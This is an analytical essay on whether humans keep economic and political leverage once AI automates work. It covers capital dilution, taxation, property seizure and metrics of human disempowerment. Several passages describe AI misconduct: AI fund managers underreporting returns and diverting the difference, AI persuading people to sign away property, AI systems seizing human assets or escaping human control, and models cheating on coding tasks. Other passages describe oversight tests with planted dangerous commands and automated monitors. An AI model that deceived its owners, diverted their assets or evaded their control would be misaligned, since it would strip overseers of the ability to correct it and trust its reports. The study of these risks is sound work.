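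Giving more people the power to disrupt raises the risk that someone will misuse it. If a million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it recklessly in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Each person's power would therefore have to be small enough for society to survive its misuse, yet large when many people acted together. Votes and strikes meet both conditions, and the shutdown devices that Trammell and Ho describe would too, if each controlled only its owner's machines. Governments would have good reason to suppress any power that let one person do great harm.

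People might also get money this way without gaining political power. In the example based on Acemoglu and Robinson, rulers who face a constant threat can keep paying people and never share power. Cordella and Onder (2020) found in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving away a small share can trigger it. Paying people directly did more to prevent conflict than paying local governments.

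Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work for long. Governments that give way can later return to repression, and AI could help them detect opponents early and defeat an uprising with drones. In a handbook chapter on AI and democracy, the political scientist Boix also expects AI to help governments monitor and repress people. In every case where threats worked, the government relied on human soldiers, who might have refused to fire or changed sides.

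A lawful power to disrupt would avoid some of these problems, because people could use it openly and agree on rules for when to stop. But a government would have to create that power and accept limits on its ability to remove it. It has the most reason to do so while it still needs people's work, but that is also when people can most easily believe they need no other protection.

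## Could people who are not needed keep what they own?

Property could protect people for longer than jobs do. Suppose people buy shares in data centers and robot factories while they still earn wages, and machines then take over all the work. If the small economy grows to 1,000 and households still own 75% of its productive assets, they can live very well on the income. But other assets may become more important than theirs, managers may keep the gains, lawmakers may turn against idle owners, or somebody may seize the assets. The owners keep their legal title in all of these cases except seizure, but they can still lose most of their power.

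### New wealth outgrows the old

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people after AGI to Europe's landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. They seemed well placed to own the new economy too, yet within 200 years they had become minor players. The argument runs as follows:

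1. A technological revolution creates new kinds of assets, which grow much faster than the old ones.
2. Existing owners cannot capture all of this growth.
3. Newcomers keep the rest and reinvest it.
4. After AGI, many of the newcomers will be AI systems.

People's share of capital then shrinks, although nobody takes anything from them and they may become much richer.

Existing owners miss some of the growth because they can't easily buy into startups, and a startup that grows fast enough can pay for its expansion out of profits. Investors also don't know how much to charge. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all of a farmer's surplus. But if a mill owner could earn 100 a year on a field that earned a farmer 10, a landlord who knew only farming might settle for a rent of 15, and the other 85 would become the mill owner's capital. Human investors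 could also charge too little when they lend to an AI that understands its own prospects much better than they do.

The size of the leak matters enormously. If existing owners capture a fraction c of all new capital, each doubling of the economy multiplies their share by (1 + c) ÷ 2. After ten doublings, an economy is about 1,000 times as large:

| Fraction of new capital that existing owners capture | Their share after ten doublings | Growth of their wealth |
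|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge suggests that existing owners capture less than half of new value today, which would dilute their share quickly. Millidge also argues that dilution would eventually happen even if only 1% of new value went to others. At that rate, however, the economy would have to double 138 times before the original owners lost half their share. The growth in computing that Restrepo cites as possible in the very long run is only about 110 doublings.

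The claim that AI systems will be among the newcomers is a more serious weakness. Industrialists could own what they earned, but AI systems can't under current law, so new fortunes would go to other people. Even that turnover would slow if AI systems also founded the new companies, as Trammell and Patel expect. The argument depends on AI autonomy, and Millidge's own remedy is accordingly for people to prevent the rise of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

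British history supports the comparison only in part. In the 1870s, fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Railways and steamships then brought in cheap American grain. The price of wheat had more than halved by 1894, and farm rents fell by around a quarter. Courts upheld the landowners' titles throughout, but the land was worth less. Yet the Grosvenor family, whose fields became the London districts of Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. Industrialization made some old assets far more valuable, and landowners could not easily have predicted which ones.

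### Managers keep the gains

Owners can also lose out if managers know much more about the business than they do, have aims of their own and are hard to replace. Shareholders already have limited control over managers, and Millidge expects AI to weaken that control further. AI managers would be faster and better informed than the owners, might coordinate with one another, and would run industries that few people understood. An investor who owned a little of everything would have no reason to study any one company closely.

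Suppose a fund's assets return 12% a year, but its AI managers report 10% and put the difference into projects of their own, which also return 12%. After 50 years, the owners' money has grown 117-fold, and they are probably happy with the managers. But they own only 41% of the combined assets, and the rest is in the managers' projects.

Shareholders of the English East India Company had a similar problem in the 18th century. After the company's army won control of Bengal in 1757, its employees there, half a year's voyage from their employers in London, made private fortunes from gifts and trade. Wars and a famine added to the company's costs, and in 1772 it had to ask the British government for a loan.

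The shareholders' later treatment is more encouraging for idle owners. Parliament ended the company's trade in 1833 but promised its shareholders 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes. The Crown took over the company's army and government in 1858, and the payments continued until 1874, when the British government bought the shares at twice their face value. Parliament enforced the claims of people who no longer controlled anything, at the expense of Indian taxpayers, who had no vote.

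Managers might not need to hide what they were doing. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI could persuade people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. Courts appoint a guardian to protect a five-year-old heir from this kind of persuasion. Adults who were as badly outmatched would need guardians too, and any guardian able to follow the transactions would probably be another AI.

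### Lawmakers turn against idle owners

People tolerate large fortunes partly because they expect the owners' work and investment to benefit everyone. If machines did the work and chose the investments, that reason would disappear. Lawmakers would then probably tax idle owners if it gained them votes or revenue, unless the owners could move their assets out of reach.

The blogger Scott Alexander considers this outcome fairly likely if democracy survives (*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Astral Codex Ten). Voters who oppose wealth taxes today might support taxing billionaires who don't work and never die. A fortune shrinks relative to the economy whenever its after-tax return is below the economy's growth rate. If capital returns 25% a year, the government takes 30% of that return and the economy grows by 20%, a family that spends nothing keeps only 35% of its original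 share after 50 years. The family is also more than 3,000 times as rich by then, so it has less influence but can still live comfortably.

Britain's landowners also lost wealth and power this way. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%. In 1909 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, rejected a budget that taxed land, and two years later it lost its power to block such budgets. Parliament raised the top rate of estate duty to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

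A tax on billionaires moves power from some people to others, and may spread it more widely, so it does not reduce human power overall. But governments could use the same authority against small savers, especially once AI companies paid most of the taxes. They could tax land whose owners refused to sell it for data centers, or let inflation shrink people's savings. A family that bought a British perpetual bond, or consol, in 1900 and kept it until the government redeemed the last consols in 2015 would have lost about 99% of the bond's value to inflation, even though Britain never defaulted on these bonds.

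### Nobody enforces the title

The argument about seizure is the simplest of all, and it applies to every kind of asset:

1. A title gives its owner control only if someone strong enough is willing to enforce it.
2. After AGI, AI systems or the people who command them will do the enforcing.
3. They could gain by taking the property of people they do not need.
4. Nothing else will stop them.

*On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases, which governments already sometimes ignore. In 2022, for example, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owned the money but could not spend it. The essay also describes a hypothetical chief executive who has secretly made an extremely capable AI loyal to himself. If the company's board voted to dismiss him, the dismissal would be legal, but the board could not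 make him leave.

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the gradual disempowerment paper, has used this reasoning against Trammell and Patel. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Dos Capital* (2026), Kulveit replied that people's shares of capital and of the useful capacity for violence would both go to zero, so their threats would stop working and they would lose control of the state.

Winning in court may not protect owners if the government doesn't enforce the ruling. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson's government did not protect the Cherokee. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty that gave up the land, and in 1838 the army forced the rest to leave. About 4,000 of them died. The United States had a signed document for the transfer, as an AI would if it persuaded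 people to sign over their property.

The claim that nothing else would stop the enforcers is much less certain than the claim that titles need enforcement. History offers cases on both sides:

| Owners | What happened | Who decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| French nobles | The revolutionary government ended their feudal dues without compensation in 1793 and sold the land of nobles who had fled. In 1825 the restored monarchy granted partial compensation. | Whoever governed in Paris |
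| British owners of enslaved people, including absentees | Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833 and paid the owners £20 million. The people they had enslaved received nothing. | A Parliament where the owners had many allies |
| Irish landlords, many of them absentees | Courts began to cut their rents in 1881. From 1903 the government lent tenants the money to buy them out, and paid the landlords a bonus for selling. | The British government |
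| Prussian landowners | They kept their estates through industrialization. In 1945 those in the Soviet zone lost all estates over 100 hectares, without compensation. | German governments, then the Soviet occupation |
| Jewish Germans | From 1938 the Nazi government forced them to give up their businesses and pay a special levy. From 1941 it took whatever deported people still owned. | The state that had once protected their titles |
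| Japanese Americans | The army removed about 120,000 people from their homes in 1942, and many sold farms and shops for a fraction of their value. In 1988 Congress granted each survivor $20,000. | The US government |
| Indian princes | They gave up their states in return for yearly payments, which the constitution of 1950 guaranteed. Parliament abolished the payments in 1971. | Elected politicians |

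Being useful was neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping property. Absentee landlords and slave owners did little of the work, but they had allies in Parliament and were well compensated even when it passed laws against their interests. Jewish Germans and Japanese Americans ran productive businesses, but this did not protect their property. People who no longer worked would initially have more political power than either minority had, but it is uncertain whether governments that did not need them would remain accountable to them.

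### Why AI systems might leave human property alone

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems could have a selfish reason to protect human owners. The example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they don't do this mainly because everyone else would then fear losing their own rights. People would invest and work less, so there would be less to buy, even for those who kept their property.

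On this view, secure property is a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. The rule doesn't depend on anyone liking Alaskans or trading with them, so the argument, unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, is meant to work even if people produce nothing. It does require many AI systems that own property under the same legal system as people and would all have something to lose if that system broke down.

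Suppose an AI owns 90 units of property and would get another 10 if AI systems divided up what humans own. If this precedent raised its risk of later losing everything to a stronger group by 12 percentage points, it would end up with 88 on average, less than it has now. If the risk rose by only 5 points, it would average 95 and gain from the theft. In this example, the AI is better off leaving people alone only if the added risk exceeds the human share of the combined property, which is 10%. People would therefore be safest when they owned very little. Even if Assadi is right, the argument gives more reason to expect that people would keep their income than that they would keep their influence over the economy.

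The main historical evidence is War Communism, the policy under which Russia's Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. Assadi said on the AXRP podcast that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the policy caused only part of the collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who did the work, and peasants who expected to lose their grain had a reason to plant less. Taking property from shareholders who do no work would not reduce output in this way, unless the AI systems that do the work expected to be next.

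### Would the AI systems expect to be next?

Filan argues that AI systems could adopt a rule that only those who produce something keep their property. That rule would protect productive AI systems but not people.

Assadi replies that the AI systems that are productive today will later become obsolete. Suppose there are three kinds of systems, A, B and C, with A the weakest. Once B and C can do everything better, the A systems will live on their savings, just as people do. So while the A systems still have work to withhold, they have reason to oppose a rule against idle owners. Working people have a similar reason to respect the savings of the retired, though Assadi is wary of this comparison because people also have special feelings about old people.

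But some systems might be confident they would never become obsolete. Assadi and Filan consider a world where such systems do 60% of the work, weaker systems do 40% and people do none. If the stronger systems robbed people, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay. Filan points out that the stronger systems could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. The other states could not do this to Alaska, since conquering it would not give them more copies of their own citizens. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. Neither claims to know how such a conflict would turn out.

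Human behavior toward animals is a problem for Assadi's argument. People could set a good example for future AI systems by not killing pigs, yet most people don't let this affect what they eat. Assadi responds that pigs cannot take part in a system of mutual rights, and that most people have never thought about how a stronger successor might treat them. AI systems would know from the start that successors were coming. This difference is real, but it makes the argument depend on AI systems being more farsighted than people have been.

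### Could they leave people out?

AI systems would probably need some system of property, because unless they all had the same goals, they would have to settle which of them could use a data center or a power plant. But they would not necessarily need the human one. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that they might recognize one another's claims and ignore ours, much as people ignore the territory that dogs claim by marking trees.

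A property register could easily record which owners were human so that they could be excluded, but it would be hard to convince every AI that no AIs would be excluded later. Assadi considers three alternatives to a property system shared by people and AIs: property for a single dominant AI, property only for systems that are extremely good at coordinating, and property for all AI systems but no people. A single AI that could do everything itself would have no reason to respect anyone's property, and Assadi accepts that the argument fails in that case. Assadi gives a 5–10% chance that an AI will improve its own software fast enough to get that far ahead.

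The other alternatives are less stable if AI systems come in many kinds and work with people in mixed organizations. Assadi argues that AI systems would still struggle to make binding promises or verify one another's intentions, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. So an alliance of all AI systems against all people might be no more natural than rival alliances that each include both. Assadi adds that denying AI systems any rights would make "AI against humans" a much more obvious dividing line.

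Assadi also compares Amazon with an ice cream seller on a beach. Amazon is far better at organizing people and contracts, but it does not rob the seller. This shows that a big gap in ability need not lead to theft. But a government stronger than Amazon protects the seller. The example would be stronger evidence if Amazon also ran the courts and the police and still did not rob the seller.

Societies have taken property from one group while keeping everyone else's fairly secure. Settlers traded land in Georgia after the Cherokee were forced out, and American property markets kept working in 1942, when Japanese Americans were interned. Assadi objects that such seizures were often irrational. Jackson's broken promises, for instance, made other Native American nations less willing to trust the United States, which made later wars worse. That may be right, but the risk of such harm did not prevent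 the seizure, and the harm fell largely on people who had not made the decision.

Expelling property owners has sometimes badly damaged a country's economy. In 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, gave most of the country's Asian residents 90 days to leave and handed their businesses to his supporters. Many of these businesses soon failed because the people who knew how to run them had left. That is a good reason not to drive out productive owners, but a country could expel owners who contribute nothing without losing any skills.

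The conquests that Assadi cites as examples of restraint have the same limitation, because the conquerors spared people who were useful to them. The British let many Indian princes keep their lands, and Spain made members of the Aztec royal family nobles, because it is easier to rule through people whom others already obey. Assadi also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which a total seizure may have served the conquerors' interests. Violence and disease killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians after British settlers arrived in 1803, and in the 1830s the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island. Assadi attributes the outcome to the huge gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system,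 and hopes that AI systems and people will have long shared a legal system before the gap between them becomes that large.

Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement might be 5–10% even if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi also expects AI systems to end up with most property in either case, because they would earn more and invest it.

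### Owners who protect one another

The enforcers might also be human. Trammell and Ho see a game among rich people behind the tax system, and that game could protect property too. Suppose one owner could steal 20 from another, but the remaining owners would then refuse to deal with the thief, which would cost the thief 5 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, losing 5 a year forever is as bad as losing 50 now, so the thief would lose more than the theft gained. The other owners join the boycott because they would be boycotted themselves if they didn't.

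People with nothing to offer cannot take part in such a boycott. If someone steals from them, only owners who have lost nothing can punish the thief. Those owners could agree to punish every theft, whoever the victim is. But the folk theorem in game theory implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. People with nothing to offer could secure almost nothing alone, so an arrangement that excludes them can be as stable as one that includes them.

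Trammell and Ho give an extreme, imaginary case of this, in which the owners of robots will deal with one another only if each makes a yearly gift to everyone else. Nothing in the theory rules this out, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The best reason for optimism is that property law already covers everyone, so owners who wanted to exclude small savers would have to agree on a new rule and on which savers it would exclude.

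### Does the forecast make sense?

Some critics think this discussion starts from an impossible premise. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and obeys the property law of 2025. Thompson thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If AI did bring abundance, Thompson expects that our ideas about property would change considerably.

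Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but objects that they also assume, without saying so, that people will survive, remain the main owners of capital and make sound investments even though AI outmatches them, and that everyone will respect people's claims, however large these become. Mowshowitz also argues that if AI systems can own property, the ones that pursue the highest returns will end up with nearly all of it, and that if they can't, they will find it hard to do business. The second claim is weaker, because an AI can already trade on behalf of a company that people own, as Luna does in its San Francisco shop.

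Trammell and Patel say they aim to work out what follows if capital drives growth, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive full automation by default. The economist Albrecht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, admits having no good intuition about galaxies in 1,000 years and so prefers to build from the basics. These are fair defenses of a conditional model, but they don't support someone who buys AI stocks today and counts on the law to protect them forever.

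The unstated premises may also be more compatible than they look, because they tend to hold or fail together. Five assumptions that each have an 80% chance of being true have only a 33% chance of all being true if they are independent, but a higher chance if they are linked in this way. In a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander describes how they might all hold. AI companies train their systems to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users and obey the law. If this still works for much more capable systems, human control and human property could survive together. The officials and executives in charge would mostly be rich people who liked the existing order, and nobody would have much time to replace it.

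Alexander presents this as one possibility among many, and agrees that people would keep nothing if AI turned out misaligned. Other commenters doubt that a specification written for chatbots would bind a far more capable AI, and note that current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks. They also worry that a company could secretly change the specification to serve itself. Alexander thinks a chief executive would find this hard to do alone, because the safety staff, the government and rival companies would all have to fail to stop it.

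Another commenter pointed out that in *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, a small committee seems to replace shareholders as the ruling group. Alexander replied that money still exists in that future, and quoted a passage in which investors become billionaires and trillionaires. But in the same passage, even the richest of them will "always be below the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs."

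## Which measures would show lost leverage better?

Wealth statistics would rank those trillionaires among the most powerful people in history, even if they had no say in what the AI systems did. Researchers have proposed measures that might do better, but Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted metrics for tracking how people lose the ability to shape collective decisions. Most of the proposed measures count what AI does, which is easier to observe than what people could still stop it from doing.

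### How much of the economy is AI?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital. National accounts contain no such figure. When a law firm pays to use an AI model, for example, only the legal advice appears in final GDP.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, roughly estimated US spending on computing for AI. They used the electricity consumption of AI data centers to work out how many hours each type of chip must have run, then multiplied those hours by the chip's rental price. They found that spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 0.7% of US GDP. They also sketch an "AI GDP", which treats AI almost like a foreign country that buys electricity and maintenance from the human economy and sells its output back. They had to assume that companies use half of their computing to develop models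 and half to run them, because there is hardly any data on the split.

The result depends heavily on the adjustment for quality. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that a dollar spent on running AI models bought about 16 times as much output each year as the year before. With that adjustment, and a smaller one for developing models, total AI production grew more than 20-fold a year. If it kept growing that fast for two more years while the rest of the economy did not grow, AI would make up about three-quarters of output at 2025 prices, though its share of actual spending might still be a few percent. They acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring equal gains in economic value.

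AI's share of spending could also stay small while AI took over most of the work. Dwarkesh Patel noted on his podcast, talking to Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy that pays for computing has fallen. Transistors got cheaper faster than people found uses for more of them. If AI replaced every clerk at almost no cost, it would hardly show up in GDP, but the clerks would still have lost their leverage.

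Official figures are a long way off. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that the tables behind US GDP distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI alone. They could build a supplementary account from company reports and commercial data, but new government surveys would take many years. Existing official statistics also miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, the research organization Epoch AI estimated in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026).

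### Who makes the decisions?

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure control more directly than a share of GDP does, but nobody collects either one for a whole economy.

To count corporate decisions, auditors would need access to companies' minutes and software logs, and a rule for deciding which ones are major. A simple count could mislead, because an AI that makes 1,000 routine purchases has less influence than a board that approves one merger. Moon and Boudreaux suggest looking at which groups can decide an outcome, how many members the smallest such group has, and how many of them are human.

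In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question. If AI systems take two of the seats, people can still decide without them, but only if all three agree. If AI systems take a third seat, people need at least one AI's vote to decide anything. Each seat adds 20 percentage points to the AI share, but people lose the power to decide on their own only when that share goes from 40% to 60%.

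Even this method can miss a loss of control. If an AI chooses which three of a hundred proposals the committee sees, all five members can be human and still have little influence. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way for people to lose power. To detect it, auditors would need to know which proposals the AI rejected and whether committee members could have retrieved them.

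The closest large dataset to a measure of unsupervised spending counts actions rather than money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions that AI agents took through its public service, such as running code or sending messages. About 73% seemed to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. One large payment could matter more than all the other actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, Anthropic's own model classified them, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real.

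Payment companies could collect better data by recording whether a person approved each purchase, only set conditions in advance, or did neither. They would also need to record how long the buyer had to cancel. These records would cover shopping and business purchases but miss decisions that involve no payment, such as which employee to fire.

### Using AI is not the same as losing power

All these measures face an objection from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, that figures on AI use do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open how to tell whether AI is helping people or displacing them. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers metrics of AI's influence over important functions of society. It could help people notice change, but AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking.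 An AI that reads scans counts toward a hospital's AI use whether it helps doctors understand their patients or leaves them signing reports they cannot check.

People who more often let AI work without asking permission have not necessarily given up control. In Anthropic's data, new users of its programming agent let it work this way in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many still supervise it by watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

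The forum post suggests supplementing usage figures with interviews and with tests of whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who uses AI to produce a particular image they have in mind has more control than one who picks the best of twenty unexpected images. Power requires understanding what one's actions will do as well as being able to affect things, so someone with a remote control for the universe but no labels on the buttons, in the post's example, is not very powerful.

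Another suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered, but people who are satisfied may not report a loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might weaken users' own judgment, for example by writing emotionally important messages that users then seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, which suggests that people can lose control in ways they like. The study looked at personal choices rather than bargaining power in an economy.

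### Can machines make more machines without people?

Trammell and colleagues at Stanford avoid counting AI use and instead track how much human work remains in a product's supply chain. They call their measure the network-adjusted capital share. It is the fraction of the price that ends up with owners of capital after one follows the money through every supplier:

network-adjusted capital share = owners' direct share + (suppliers' share × suppliers' own network-adjusted capital share)

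Suppose a robot sells for 100. The factory pays 30 to its workers, 30 to its owners and 40 to its suppliers, and half of what the suppliers receive eventually goes to capital. The robot's network-adjusted capital share is then 30% + 40% × 50%, or 50%. If the factory replaces all its workers and the owners keep the savings, the share rises to 80%. The remaining 20% still goes to people who help make the parts. At 100%, machines could build more machines with no paid human work at any stage.

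The remaining warning time could then be short. In an interview published by Forethought, a physicist estimated that an economy that could reproduce itself would double roughly once a year if labor were free, based on tables of what industries buy from one another. At that pace, the number of machines would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

The data show no sign of this so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* reported in July 2026 that the network-adjusted capital share of electronics was flat or falling slightly. Trammell put that share at around 50% in the conversation with Imas and Patel. The highest network-adjusted share in any sector was also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. By contrast, the ordinary capital share was one of only two of the tracker's 12 indicators that it classed as strong evidence of an economic transformation.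 This supports the earlier conclusion that American workers have lost bargaining power even though the economy still depends on their work.

This measure shows dependence on people better than the labor share does, but higher profits can distort it too. If the robot maker raises its price from 100 to 150 and its costs stay the same, the network-adjusted capital share rises from 50% to 67%, even though people do as much of the work as before. Even at a share of 99%, production could still stop without a few technicians. Because electronics supply chains cross many borders, a national figure also depends on how statisticians treat imported parts.

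Trammell points out that even fully automating some goods could raise the whole economy's labor share if spending moved to human performers. It therefore helps to track the supply chains separately.

### Measuring what people can withhold

The most direct measure of workers' leverage is their withdrawal loss. The earlier calculation derived it from the labor share and σ, the ease of replacing people with machines, so it requires a good estimate of σ. The Stanford lab left σ out of its tracker because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain.

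Governments could get a rough estimate of workers' leverage by asking the operators of power stations, ports, farms and data centers how much they could produce, and for how long, if nobody came to work. The answers would have to account for how these places depend on one another. A data center that could run for 90 days without staff would stop after three days if its power station shut down then for lack of staff. Companies might exaggerate how well they could cope to discourage strikes, so inspectors would need to check some answers with drills. The result would still overstate the leverage of people who cannot organize, and it would not show how long it would take to replace workers permanently.

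Goods that people value for their human element need different data. Imas proposes asking buyers how much more they would pay for a service if a person did one part of it, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis that AI had prepared. In an experiment with real payments, people offered much more for an art print by a person than for one by AI. When told there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human-made print but about the same for the AI one. Part of the extra value came from having the only copy, so multiplying the price of a one-of-a-kind print by the number of prints would greatly exaggerate what people would lose without human artists.

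The sources of public revenue show whether a government depends on its people's work. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes supplied about 35% of US federal revenue and personal income tax about 49%. If three-quarters of the income tax fell on pay, about 72% of revenue came from taxes on work. Tax agencies already hold most of the records needed to replace this assumption with an estimate.

But if Congress replaced payroll taxes with a tax on AI companies, the figure would fall by about half even though the country needed its workers as much as before. Much of the new tax revenue would also disappear if technicians stopped maintaining the machines. A better measure would therefore be how much revenue the government would lose if people stopped working, but calculating that requires estimating the withdrawal loss first. Neither version measures voters' power over a government that doesn't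 need their taxes.

The share of output that people buy for their own use is easier to measure, and it could show a loss of leverage that doesn't appear in ownership figures. In the earlier example of relative disempowerment, households still owned 75% of productive assets, but their purchases could make up at most 30% of output.

Comparing countries on this measure would be misleading. Household consumption is about 40% of GDP in China and nearly 70% in the United States, mainly because China saves and invests more. The American figure also includes government-funded medical care and the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves. A large fall within one country would be more worrying than a low level, but statisticians would still have to check whether people had chosen the extra investment and expected to benefit from it.

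### Can owners reverse a decision?

For owners, a good test is how often they manage to reverse an AI decision that they would not want. That requires three things:

chance of reversal = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance that the order takes effect

If the chances are 14%, 50% and 90%, owners reverse only about 6% of such decisions, even though the orders they give nearly always work.

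Counting reversals would not reveal these chances, because a low count could mean either that the AI makes few mistakes or that nobody is checking. The forum post suggests planting errors to see whether overseers catch them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. A research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers and asked for their approval as usual. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

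An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Letting software review the agent's work would therefore leave more of it unsupervised by people, but would prevent more of what users didn't want. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check its default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Even so, a person's sign-off is poor evidence of control.

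People seem to exercise more control over larger choices. Users of the same product approve 97% of requests to take single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. An indicator based on routine approvals would not show this difference.

Tests with planted errors also have limits. According to a reply to the forum post, they mostly catch the kinds of failure testers expect, and miss organizations whose staff notice a problem but respond slowly or keep quiet for fear of liability. A company might also pass every test of single decisions but be unable to operate for a week without its AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking whether an organization could restore human decision-making, which requires people who still know how to do the work.

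### Four invented economies

The table compares four different economies that could all have the same ownership and management statistics. In each, households own 75% of productive assets and AI manages 90% of those assets.

- **Secure owners** have no jobs but can stop or redirect their machines, and courts and police reliably support them.
- **Owners in name** also have no jobs, and nobody obeys them if they try to stop the machines.
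- **Indispensable workers** receive 5% of income, but 90% of output would disappear without them.
- **Luxury workers** receive 80% of income for performances that people enjoy but could easily live without.

Neither group of workers has any control over the machines. A false alarm is a reading that suggests people have lost leverage when they still have it, and a missed alarm is one that suggests they still have leverage when they have lost it.

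| Economy | Do people have leverage? | Labor share | Household ownership share | AI-managed share | Withdrawal loss if people stop working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure owners | Yes | 0%, false alarm | 75%, correct | 90%, false alarm | 0%, false alarm |
| Owners in name | No | 0%, correct | 75%, missed alarm | 90%, correct | 0%, correct |
| Indispensable workers | Yes | 5%, false alarm | 75%, correct | 90%, false alarm | 90%, correct |
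| Luxury workers | Very little | 80%, missed alarm | 75%, missed alarm | 90%, correct | 80%, missed alarm |

The labor share is correct only in the case of the owners in name. Household ownership and AI management are each correct in two cases, but only because they give the same reading in every case. The cases are extreme, so the table does not show how often each measure would fail in practice.

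Withdrawal loss also fails twice, but both failures can be fixed. The secure owners can withhold their machines as well as their work. If output is proportional to the number of machines running, shutting theirs down would cut output by 75%. The owners in name only would still cause no loss, because their machines would keep running.

At market prices, the luxury workers' performances are worth 80% of output, but people could live well without them, as in Trammell's example of concerts. A better measure of the workers' leverage is how much buyers would give up to get all the performances back.

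Without these changes, no column in the table distinguishes the secure owners from the owners in name. The reversal test would, because only the secure owners' orders to stop would take effect. Owners could try the test by ordering a data center to shut down for an hour, but a successful drill would not prove that the machines would also stop if the owners meant to keep them off.
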